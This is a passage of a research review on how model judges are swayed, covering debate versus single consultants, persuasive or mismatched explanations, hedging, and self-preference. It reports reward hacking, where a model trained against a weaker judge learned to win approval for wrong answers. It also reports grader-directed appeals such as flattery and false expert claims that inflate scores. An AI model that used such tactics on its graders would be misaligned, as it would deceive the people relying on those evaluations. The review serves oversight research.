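A model judge with the full story reached 92.5% accuracy. Arguments from a single consultant barely helped model judges, even though the consultant had read the story and could quote from it. Human judges did better, but most of their errors with a consultant came when the consultant argued for the wrong answer.

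More selection for persuasiveness (a larger *N*) lowered the judge's accuracy with consultants but raised it in debate. Consultants won more often as *N* grew, but the gain was larger for those defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues also built 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and refinement, and ran a tournament between them. All 20 were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same debater faced each other on new questions, the judge was more accurate if the debater was more persuasive.

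### Why an opponent matters

The accounting for consultancy is simple. Let *w*₊ be the share of cases that a consultant wins when defending the right answer, and *w*₋ the share it wins when defending the wrong one. Each assignment occurs half the time, so the judge's accuracy is

$$\frac{w_+ + (1 - w_-)}{2}$$

A consultant that always wins reduces the judge's accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. More persuasion raises accuracy only if it increases the consultant's win rate on right answers (*w*₊) by more than its win rate on wrong answers (*w*₋). Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants had more room to improve on wrong answers because earlier training had already made them good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones.

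A small model shows why debate can behave differently. Suppose an argument's strength is *s* + *d* when it defends the right answer and *s* − *d* when it defends the wrong one. Here *s* is general persuasiveness, which works for any option, and *d* is the advantage of having the truth on one's side. A judge accepts a lone consultant with probability σ(strength), where σ is again the logistic function. In a debate, only the difference in strength counts, as in the Bradley-Terry model, so the right side wins with probability

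$$\sigma\big((s+d)-(s-d)\big) = \sigma(2d)$$

General persuasiveness (*s*) cancels out in a debate, so with *d* = 1 the judge is right 88% of the time for any value of *s*. In consultancy, accuracy falls from 73% when *s* = 0 to 61% when *s* = 2 and 52% when *s* = 4. These numbers are only illustrative, but they move in the same direction as the consultancy results.

A style available to both sides has no effect in this model, so it can't explain why accuracy rose in debates. Something else must have increased *d*, most likely quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, and the side defending the truth will usually find better passages to quote. Khan and colleagues also tested judges with quotations alone, with arguments alone, and with both. Accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Adding the debaters' arguments to the quotations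 made the judge less accurate in both debate and consultancy.

This result doesn't isolate the effect of wording, though it comes closer than anything else in the study. The prose contained reasons and interpretations as well as tone, and a misleading interpretation of a genuine quotation can deceive a judge even when it is plainly written.

The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally persuasive. If the wrong side is more persuasive by *δ*, the right side wins with probability σ(2*d* − *δ*), which is only 27% when *d* = 1 and *δ* = 3. To avoid such gaps, Khan and colleagues rejected debate arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, because they found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, rated debaters who wrote 200 or 300 words higher than those who wrote 100. In an ordinary pairwise evaluation, by contrast, the two answers can differ in length and polish, and they don't respond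 to each other.

Another result fits the idea that a lone advocate's influence is systematic. When the researchers asked the GPT-4-Turbo judge for several verdicts and took the majority, accuracy rose by four points in debate but fell slightly in consultancy. A majority vote removes random errors, but it doesn't help if the consultant pushes every verdict in the same direction.

Debaters' advantage when arguing for the correct answer may come partly from the honesty training of current models. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, and they adjusted the prompts and chose more defensible wrong options to reduce this. A model without that training might defend wrong answers better. And if debaters couldn't offer verifiable quotations, the one assigned the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge without the text couldn't refute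 it.

### Judges who can already see the question

Hiding a story from the judge is convenient for experiments, but in most evaluations the judge sees everything the answering model sees and knows less or reasons worse. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations using nine tasks, each reduced to two answer options. In three tasks, the arguing models had a text that the judge lacked. Five others, including MMLU, had no hidden text, and the last used questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answers, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

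Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across the tasks, but debate did not always improve on answering alone. On tasks with a hidden text, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than answering alone, though reading the text worked better still. On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

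More persuasive debaters also helped less than in the work of Khan and colleagues. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to make debaters win more often, but it didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. Stronger debating models improved accuracy on the tasks with a hidden text and made little difference on the others. This fits the explanation based on quotations. Selecting for persuasiveness makes the judge more accurate when it brings out evidence that the judge lacks and can trust, and there is less such evidence when the judge has already seen the whole question.

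Kenton and colleagues also studied *open consultancy*, where the consultant defends the option it would choose itself. This is closer to everyday use than an assigned role, and it matches the Ilse example, where the model argues for B because B is its answer. On the text-only tasks without a hidden text, the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the right option 84% of the time, so a judge who accepted every argument would also score 84% and never catch a mistake. The judges came close to accepting every argument. They were about as likely to side with the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong.

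If a developer used those verdicts as a reward, training would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. In open debate, where one debater defends its own choice and another must oppose it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices than they did without an opponent, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

Question difficulty, as well as persuasion, may explain why judges accepted the wrong choices. Judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong option itself than when the researchers had assigned it, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions in the first case were harder. If Gemini 1.5 Pro gets a question wrong, a weaker judge may get it wrong too, even before reading any arguments.

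They also examined 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic. In 11 of these, the judge made its own logical error, often after the debater defending the correct answer had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case. Of the 12 from TruthfulQA, six involved ambiguous questions that the debater defending the wrong answer had interpreted in its favour. In two more, that debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. Better wording from the debater defending the correct answer would probably not have changed the judge's decision on most of the logic questions.

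### People gained and model judges mostly didn't

The judges in these experiments answered only after reading the arguments, so the studies compare groups of verdicts but don't show individual judges changing their minds. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge for an answer both before and after the arguments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments. The 507 human participants were split across five conditions, and roughly half of those in each started with a false belief about the general topic.

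Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, a statistically significant gain. Among those who talked to a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is not a reliable change. The consultant argued for the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the other half, so people could have been persuaded without the average changing.

Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, one of their model judges, to start from either a true or a false belief about the topic. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% among those with the false one. The consultant persuaded some judges in both groups to give up their starting beliefs, which helped the false option in the first group and the true option in the second. Average accuracy therefore fell only from 51.5% to 48%.

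Without instructed beliefs, the model judges differed widely:

| Judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%, about as much as debate did, so adding an opponent did not clearly help.

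Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Most model judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training and had little to gain, while the judges of Khan and colleagues started near chance because they couldn't read the story. That explains small gains but not losses. Gemma-3-4B chose the right answer in most cases before reading both sides, but in only about half afterward. Carro and colleagues suggest that small models are too weak to evaluate the arguments of a much stronger debater. In the model above, such a judge can't detect *d*, so its verdict depends on whatever else differs between the arguments. They also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

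The human result needs some caution. Final accuracy was 57.6%, which is not far above chance and well below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them, so the answer key may contain some errors. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the other group, which left it more room to improve.

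### Training with an opponent

In most of these debate experiments, researchers selected arguments from finished models or simply prompted for them. Training a model on a judge's verdicts gives it thousands of attempts to learn what the judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) examined this on mathematics problems with checkable final answers, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. The trained model was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

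The model quickly learned to exploit this judge's errors when it trained against the judge alone. When a critic argued against the model's solutions during training, the judge remained reliable, and the model reached higher accuracy on held-out problems and maintained it for many more training steps.

This bears on the dispute over the missing stories, because mathematics problems don't depend on a long passage that the software might cut off. Having a judge weaker than itself seems to be enough for a model to learn to win approval for wrong answers. However, the judge here is also a model, and its errors may have little to do with tone or layout. A solution could pass because it hides a faulty step in a long calculation, whatever its style.

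The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that this may happen if training places no constraints on the players. Carro and colleagues report that in 2026 work by Wells and colleagues, debate training against a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Such a judge could reject a correct solution because the objection to it was more convincing.

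## The same answer with different wording

Arguments trained or selected to be convincing differ from ordinary answers in content as well as wording. To isolate the effect of wording, an experimenter can keep the answer fixed and vary only the text around it. In the Ilse example, the judge would always see option B, sometimes alone, sometimes with the confident paragraph and sometimes with the same points in flatter prose. Any difference between the verdicts would then have to come from the text. This design tests the third link, the claim that style sways judges on questions with an answer key.

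### One answer in six settings

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of experiment on 14 models that accept images and text. Its benchmark, JUPE, has 250 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. Some questions are multiple choice, and others ask for a number, a yes or no, or a short phrase. The judge receives the image, the question and one proposed answer, but not the answer key. It rates the answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The first two ratings count as rejection and the last two as acceptance.

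The main experiment uses 180 of the questions. GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, supplied the answers, of which 84 were right and 96 wrong. Judges saw each answer in six settings:

- **No explanation:** the answer alone.
- **Plain:** a short justification that GPT-5.4 mini wrote for the answer afterwards.
- **Chain of thought:** the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote while answering.
- **Persuasive:** the chain of thought, rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, threats or an appeal to experts.
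- **Vacuous:** a stock paragraph about careful examination that never mentions the question's subject.
- **Mismatched:** a chain of thought for a different question from the same domain.

The instructions set a length of 80–100 words for the plain, chain-of-thought and persuasive texts, so length can explain little of any difference between them. The persuasive rewrites also had to keep the original evidence and add no new visual details. One example question is which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per person. The chain of thought compares the right-hand ends of the lines and names Ethiopia. A persuasive version makes the same comparison but presents it as a standard that "everyone would agree on". Comparing the chain-of-thought and persuasive texts therefore comes close to testing rhetorical style alone.

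The table shows the averages over the 14 judges.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Vacuous | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Mismatched | 74.5 | 54.0 |

All three kinds of plausible explanation made judges reject wrong answers less often, by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Even when judges had rated an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time with a plausible one, compared with 10% with the vacuous text.

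Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a chain of thought, the average judge accepted about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers, but also about 10 more of the 84 right ones, which nearly offset the added errors.

That balance depends on what share of the answers are right. Suppose 84% were right, as in the open consultancy that Kenton and colleagues studied. With the same rejection rates, adding chains of thought would raise the judge's accuracy from 71% to 79%, even though the judge would catch fewer mistakes.

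These judges would also overestimate a model's accuracy if they were used to measure it. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of the 180 questions correctly, but the average judge accepted about 67% of its answers when they came without explanations and 79% when they came with chains of thought.

### Readiness to accept and ability to tell apart

Signal detection theory separates two things that accuracy mixes together. Suppose a judge forms an impression of each answer's quality and accepts the answer if the impression is above a threshold *c*. Impressions vary around an average of +*d′*/2 for right answers and −*d′*/2 for wrong ones, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let CRR be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects (correct rejections) and IRR the share of right answers that it rejects (incorrect rejections). With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

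$$\text{CRR} = \Phi\big(c + \tfrac{1}{2}d'\big), \qquad \text{IRR} = \Phi\big(c - \tfrac{1}{2}d'\big)$$

Applying the inverse function *z* to both sides and solving gives

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(\text{CRR}) + z(\text{IRR})\big], \qquad d' = z(\text{CRR}) - z(\text{IRR})$$

The threshold *c* is the *decision criterion*. It is zero when it lies halfway between the two averages, and the further it falls below zero, the more readily the judge accepts any answer. The distance *d′* is the *discriminability*, which is zero for a judge that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

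The averages in the table give these values:

| | *z*(CRR) | *z*(IRR) | *c* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Chain of thought | −0.565 | −1.190 | −0.88 | 0.63 |

The judges became much more likely to accept answers, while their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly changed. Cai and colleagues computed *c* and *d′* for each judge and then averaged them. Because *z* isn't linear, their figures differ slightly from those calculated from the averages. They report that chains of thought lowered *c* by 0.45, compared with 0.42 in the table, and that plain and persuasive texts lowered it by 0.39. Their average changes in *d′* were between +0.04 and +0.09, with wide confidence intervals. For chains of thought the interval is −0.10 to +0.31, so the data are consistent with either a real gain in discrimination or a small loss.

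The formulas give the same change in criterion whether the judges lowered their threshold or the explanations made every answer look better by the same amount, so the change doesn't show that the judges became lax. A judge that has trouble reading a scan might reasonably treat a coherent description of it as evidence, but wrong answers come with coherent descriptions too.

The same model also predicts accuracy in pairwise comparison. A judge that compares a right answer with a wrong one and picks whichever makes the better impression will be correct with probability Φ(*d′*/√2). That is 65% when neither answer has an explanation and 67% when both have a chain of thought, so the shift in criterion doesn't reduce accuracy. But it drops to 55% if only the wrong answer has a chain of thought, and rises to 76% if only the right answer has one. Cai and colleagues didn't test pairs, and real judges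 may behave differently when they see two answers side by side.

### What rhetoric added

The persuasive texts misled judges slightly less than the chains of thought they came from. If rhetorical style drove the effect, they should have misled judges more. On a further set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, persuasive texts lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 11.6 points, and plain texts lowered it by 15.5.

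Cai and colleagues also had three models rate, from 1 to 5, how hard each text pushed the reader by means other than describing the evidence. The ratings averaged about 1.5 for plain explanations and chains of thought, and between 1.84 and 2.97 for the 41 techniques. They did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the rejection of wrong answers. Threats, which the raters found most rhetorical, lowered it by 15.2 points, and dense information, which they found least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4. The three raters agreed closely about which techniques were more rhetorical, so unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain the lack of correlation. The judges, however, agreed poorly about which techniques worked.

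Both controls made judges stricter. The vacuous text, which looks like an explanation but gives no reason to accept the answer, raised *c* slightly, by 0.08, and the mismatched text raised it by 0.95. Plausible support for the particular answer misled judges, and rhetoric had no measurable additional effect.

This is serious evidence against one version of the style hypothesis, that added rhetoric makes a fluent, confident explanation more misleading. However, even the most rhetorical technique averaged below 3 on the five-point scale. More importantly, the plain explanations were already fluent and confident. A post-trained model wrote them, and in the one about the chart it called Ethiopia "the correct choice" without hedging. JUPE has no version that gives the same reasons in clumsy or hesitant prose, so it can't show whether fluency and confidence themselves make explanations more misleading.

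The vacuous text can't settle that question because it differs from a plausible explanation in style as well as content. Human raters gave it 3.2 out of 5 for readability, compared with an average of about 4.8 for the plausible texts they rated, and it ends with a claim of only "moderate confidence".

The style hypothesis predicted that a judge would move towards an answer after reading a rationale for it, and would move less if the wording was plainer. The JUPE judges generally moved towards the answer, but showed no sign of moving less when the wording was plainer.

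A side experiment suggests that the format of a response can also matter. The judge normally receives the answer and the explanation in separate fields, but Cai and colleagues also tested merging them into one response ending with the answer. For six open models acting as judges, explanations in the merged format raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points when the fields were separate. Ratings without an explanation were almost the same in both formats. Since models normally give their answer and reasons in one piece of text, the main results may understate the effect for these judges.

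In the other experiment, on the everyday scenes, the researchers drew a red box around the object named in the answer. This lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers from 57.5% with a plain explanation to 50.3%. The box shows where the object is, which is no reason to think that the object answers the question.

### Which judges moved

The averages combine models with very different results. This table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each of six of the judges rejected, and each judge's accuracy when it answered the questions itself.

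| Judge | Own accuracy | No explanation | Plain | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0 | 61.5 | 67.7 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2 | 17.7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 47.2 | 28.1 | 38.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50.0 | 43.8 | 26.0 | 21.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 42.8 | 41.7 | 10.4 | 12.7 |

The eight open models lost about 20 points on average. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13, and the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Luna's gain may not be stable, because on the everyday scenes its rejection of wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 70.8% with plain explanations. All the proprietary judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting their interface offered, so the results may not hold when these models reason at length. Asking six open models to reason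 before their verdict reduced the effect only modestly.

GPT-5.4 mini accepted 82% of its own wrong answers when judging them before it saw any explanation. Qwen3-VL-32B was about as accurate on the questions but accepted only 56%. GPT-5.4 mini probably accepted more because it made the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering.

Familiarity does not explain the effect of the texts well. GPT-5.4 mini wrote them, yet the largest drops were in Qwen and InternVL models. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations instead, the average drop was 12.4 points, compared with 12.7 for GPT-5.4 mini's, and mostly the same judges were the most affected.

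Lack of knowledge explains more. On average, the judges could answer only 52% of the questions themselves, so they often had no firm view. Cai and colleagues also tested 11 of the judges with a blank image in place of the real one. Plain explanations lowered these judges' rejection of wrong answers from 60% to 37% with the blank image and from 43% to 26% with the real one. The text had somewhat more influence when the judge had nothing to check it against, as with a judge who can't read the story about Ilse.

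But ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The remaining 70 questions in JUPE are easy, and the judges could answer 93.2% of them correctly. GPT-5.4 mini wrote deliberately wrong answers to these questions, and persuasive texts still lowered the judges' rejection of those answers from 84% to 77%, about half the drop in the main experiment. The researchers didn't try plain explanations on this set, so the result doesn't help compare rhetoric with ordinary support.

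### Appeals to the grader

An earlier experiment did find an effect of persuasive phrasing. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a solution with a deliberate error for each of up to 540 mathematics problems from six tests. They then added short appeals that left the mathematics unchanged. These were claims that experts or most people agreed with the solution, flattery of the judge, requests for sympathy, and calls for the judge to be consistent with its past verdicts. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5. Some of the problems came from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, but the judges graded worked solutions, not chosen options.

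Hwang and colleagues report that persuasive language inflated scores by up to 8% on average. The 8% figure comes from one judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on 40 competition problems, where the average score rose from 3.88 to 4.19. Hwang and colleagues also give an average increase for each kind of appeal, with consistency the highest at 3.55%, but these averages exclude all cases where the score didn't rise.

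The full results for four judges on six tests are more mixed. Across all 24 combinations of judge and test, appeals to consistency raised scores by an average of 3.2% and appeals that stressed the writer's effort raised them by 2.2%. Claims of majority support lowered scores by 0.7% and pleas for sympathy lowered them by 1.0%. GPT-4o gave lower scores with the appeal than without it in 28 of its 42 combinations of test and appeal.

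Only some of these appeals are style in the sense used here. A false claim that an expert has checked the solution is false evidence. Drawing attention to effort is closer to pure rhetoric, because effort has no bearing on whether the mathematics is right.

The experiment also can't separate a change in *c* from a change in *d′*. All the solutions contained errors, so the scores could have risen because the judges became more generous to any solution, correct or not. A matching set of correct solutions would have shown whether their scores rose as much.

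Hwang and colleagues also ran a pairwise test on 100 problems, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the judge. Adding an appeal to consistency to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. Almost all of the net gain came from ties, which fell from 23% to 17.5%, while the other solution's share of wins only fell from 41% to 40.5%.

The conflict with JUPE is smaller than it first appears. A rise of about 3% on a typical score of 3.5 is roughly 0.1 points, or 2% of the scale. JUPE could easily miss an effect of that size when it compares persuasive explanations with ordinary ones. Hwang and colleagues' appeals are also addressed to the grader and concern the grading, whereas JUPE's persuasive texts mostly contain arguments for the answer. In both studies, warning the judge about persuasion gave limited protection.

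### Certainty as a tie-breaker

Tests of hedging can change style with less effect on content, since a writer can add "I think" to a sentence and leave the rest alone. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested hedging in short answers to 320 factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each question had a right and a wrong answer, each written in a confident and a hedged version. The questions were not multiple choice. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also saw the reference answer, so it could check correctness directly.

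When it graded one answer at a time, hedging made no difference. It accepted 99.84% of the confident right answers and 99.92% of the hedged ones. Pairwise comparison gave a very different result:

| Pair | Confident wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Confident and wrong against hedged and right | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the judge could have declared a tie, but it almost always picked the confident one. In the discordant pairs, where the confident answer was wrong, it picked that answer only twice in 1,280 comparisons. A judge can therefore strongly prefer one style and still be almost perfectly accurate, as long as it can identify the right answer.

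This result is limited because the judge had the reference answer, which makes judging as easy as possible. Without the reference, many discordant pairs would look like ties to the judge, and a preference that is harmless here could decide them. The experiment didn't test a judge without the reference, and it used only one judge and very short answers.

In a pilot of the experiment with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of confident right answers but only 60% of hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik traced at least part of the gap to unnatural or ambiguous wording, especially in Hindi, and the gap disappeared after they rewrote the templates. Templates meant to change only an answer's tone can accidentally change its meaning as well.

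Datta and Baitalik had expected a penalty because of earlier work by Lee and colleagues, who built a benchmark called EMBER to test how judges respond to expressions of certainty and uncertainty. By Datta and Baitalik's account, judges in that work marked answers down for such expressions, especially those of uncertainty, even when the content was correct, both when grading single answers and when comparing pairs. The two studies agree about pairs. For single answers, they may differ because of the judges or the wording of the hedges, and the newer result is too narrow to overturn the older one.

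Length and emotional tone can also change pairwise verdicts. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write a better and a worse answer to each of 500 mathematics and science questions. They then had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be longer or more emotional, with instructions not to change their correctness. The six judge models, all from 2024 or earlier, compared written answers rather than choosing among multiple-choice options. The answers in each pair also differed in overall quality, so a changed verdict doesn't necessarily mean that the judge chose an incorrect answer.

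Extra length changed 2–12% of the verdicts, while repeating the same comparison changed at most 3%. Emotional tone changed 20–35%, mostly against the emotional answer. The judges' accuracy typically fell when the better answer was made emotional and tended to rise when the worse one was. Style evidently affects the judges in these comparisons, but expressive answers aren't necessarily persuasive, and the judges may respond best to a plain, assured tone.

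Ye and colleagues found stronger biases on a second set of answer pairs, drawn from preference data, and suggest that the answers in those pairs were closer in quality. That would fit the idea that style acts as a tie-breaker. However, they tested length and emotional tone on the first set and other changes, such as fake citations, on the second, so the different changes could also explain the stronger biases.

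### Rewording an explanation or falsifying it

JUPE varied rhetoric while trying to keep the evidence, but it didn't include a version with the same style and altered facts. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) made that comparison with 400 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The questions were open-ended, not multiple choice. A DeepSeek model wrote an answer and a rationale, then judged in a separate call whether the passages supported the answer. The passages and answer stayed fixed, while the rationale was either the original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, or a version with a false detail. Some false details replaced a name, date or place, and others made the rationale point to a different answer.

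When the judge was asked only about support for the answer, paraphrasing changed 0–2.5% of verdicts, depending on the dataset, and false details changed 10–22%. When the judge was also told to check the rationale, paraphrasing changed 1–4% and false details changed 34–55%. Most of these changes were towards rejection. In a human check of 50 paraphrases, only 36 strictly preserved the meaning, so some of paraphrasing's small effect may come from changes in meaning.

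In this test, content mattered far more than wording. But the paraphrases weren't designed to be more convincing than the originals, so the test shows only that ordinary rewording had little effect on this judge's verdicts. Mahbub and Feng's two-word changes did affect verdicts, but their judges chose between two answers, where a small difference can decide the outcome. Zhang and Wu's judge assessed one answer at a time and was given the evidence.

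The judge also accepted some rationales that contained false details. In an audit, people who didn't know the judge's verdicts reviewed ten of these rationales, and they rejected nine of them or marked them unclear.

When the rationale was removed altogether, the overall share of answers that the judge called supported changed by at most three percentage points, far less than in JUPE. This judge accepted 86–97% of answers without a rationale, which left little room for explanations to raise that share. It also had the evidence as text, which may be easier for language models to check than an image.

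Zhang and Wu then had the judge give separate verdicts on the answer, the rationale and the whole output for 100 of the questions. When names or dates in the rationale were swapped, the judge still marked the answer as supported by the passages in 90% of cases, but it marked the rationale as faithful in 12% and the whole output as supported in 12%. A single verdict on an answer and its rationale can therefore depend mostly on the rationale. This may also be why JUPE's judges rejected 54% of correct answers that came with an explanation for a different question.

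## Judges' verdicts on unaltered multiple-choice answers

Rewording an answer tests whether style can sway a judge, but doesn't measure how often judges err on the answers that models normally give. To measure that, researchers ask model judges to choose between models' unaltered answers and check the verdicts against the answer key. Most of these studies look at *self-preference*, in which a judge chooses its own answer over another model's. Self-preference is *harmful* when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other one is right.

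Self-preference tests the third link only indirectly, because a judge may also stick with its own wrong answer out of mistaken belief or by guessing.

### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Chen and colleagues had 11 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families answer 1,000 MMLU questions and then judge their own answers against those of seven rivals. The judges saw no author names and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The researchers measured harmful self-preference by counting how often a judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong and the rival's was right.

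When its own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it 73% of the time on average, against 30% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Models that answered more questions correctly generally also stuck more often with their wrong answers. Yet most of strong models' self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in a discordant pair, that answer was right 84% of the time on average.

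Both averages for Qwen2.5-72B hide large differences between rivals (%):

| Rival | Picked its own answer when wrong | Own picks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.7 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.2 | 96.0 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 88.9 | 93.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 93.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 92.7 |

Against Llama-3.2-1B, the judge never rejected its own answer when that answer was wrong, so its correct verdicts, 90.8% of discordant pairs, must all have come from pairs in which Qwen's answer was right. Combined with the 92.7% in the table, this implies that Qwen was right in about 93% of the pairs. Always choosing Qwen's answer would therefore have been slightly more accurate than the judge. A model that answers well can have a high share of justified self-preference without being good at judging.

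The 100% figure is also weaker evidence of poor judging than it seems. When a one-billion-parameter model is marked right and a 72-billion-parameter model is marked wrong, the small model may have guessed the right option and explained it badly, or the answer key may be faulty. In either case, a careful reader without the key could well prefer the larger model's answer.

The link between ability and harmful self-preference may have a similar cause. Chen and colleagues suggest that stronger models are overconfident, but strong and weak models are judging different questions. A strong model makes mistakes on fewer and probably harder questions, and whatever caused a mistake when it answered is likely to cause the same mistake when it judges. A weak model's mistakes include many that it could correct on a second look.

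### A small bias can hide many errors

Mahbub and Feng ran a comparable test on QuALITY, with five judges that could read the passage. Each answer was an option letter with a short rationale. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of its discordant pairs against other models, but won 66% by the answer key. Weaker judges underrated their own answers, often choosing a rival's when theirs was right.

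Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this kind of gap into two parts. Let Acc be the share of discordant pairs in which the judge's own answer is right. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when it is right, and ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the rate when it is wrong. Overall, the judge picks its own answer in a share Acc·LSP + (1 − Acc)·ILSP of pairs. Subtracting the share it deserves gives

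$$\text{Bias} = (1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})$$

The first term is credit for wrong answers, and the second is missed credit for right ones. Take a judge with Acc = 0.8, LSP = 0.9 and ILSP = 0.3. In 100 pairs, its own answer is right in 80, and it picks that answer in 72 of them. Its own answer is wrong in the other 20, and it picks that answer in 6 of them. The judge therefore credits itself with 78 wins when it should have 80, so the bias is only 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02 even though 14 of its verdicts are wrong.

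Now suppose the judge becomes more willing to pick its own answers, right or wrong, so that LSP rises to 0.95 and ILSP to 0.5. The bias becomes 0.10 − 0.04 = +0.06, but the judge still gives 14 wrong verdicts. This resembles the shift in decision criterion that explanations caused in JUPE. A judge with a bias near zero can therefore be inaccurate, and its bias can grow without its accuracy falling.

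DeepSeek-V3's seven-point gap fits many combinations of its harmful rate and the rate at which it rejects its own right answers. If it never rejected a right answer, its harmful rate would be 0.07/0.34, or about 21%. If it rejected one in five, its harmful rate would be about 59%. Researchers need to report the two rates separately.

### Changing two words, or the whole text

Mahbub and Feng suspected that judges favour their own answers partly because they recognise them. In a separate prompt, they showed each judge two answers and asked which one it had written. In the harmful cases, whether a judge named an answer as its own correlated with whether it preferred that answer (0.63).

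The two-word synonym test altered only the judge's rationale and left the rival's answer unchanged. All five judges became better at spotting their own mistakes, as did four others in a follow-up test. Mistral-Small-24B picked the rival's correct answer in 26.8% of harmful cases before the replacement and 33.5% after it. Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.5-Air each gained a little over three percentage points.

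The altered answers had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer in the pair. If the synonyms had simply made the text clumsier, those judges should have turned against it too, so worse writing can't easily explain the effect. The difference between judges points to familiarity rather than a style that convinces every reader.

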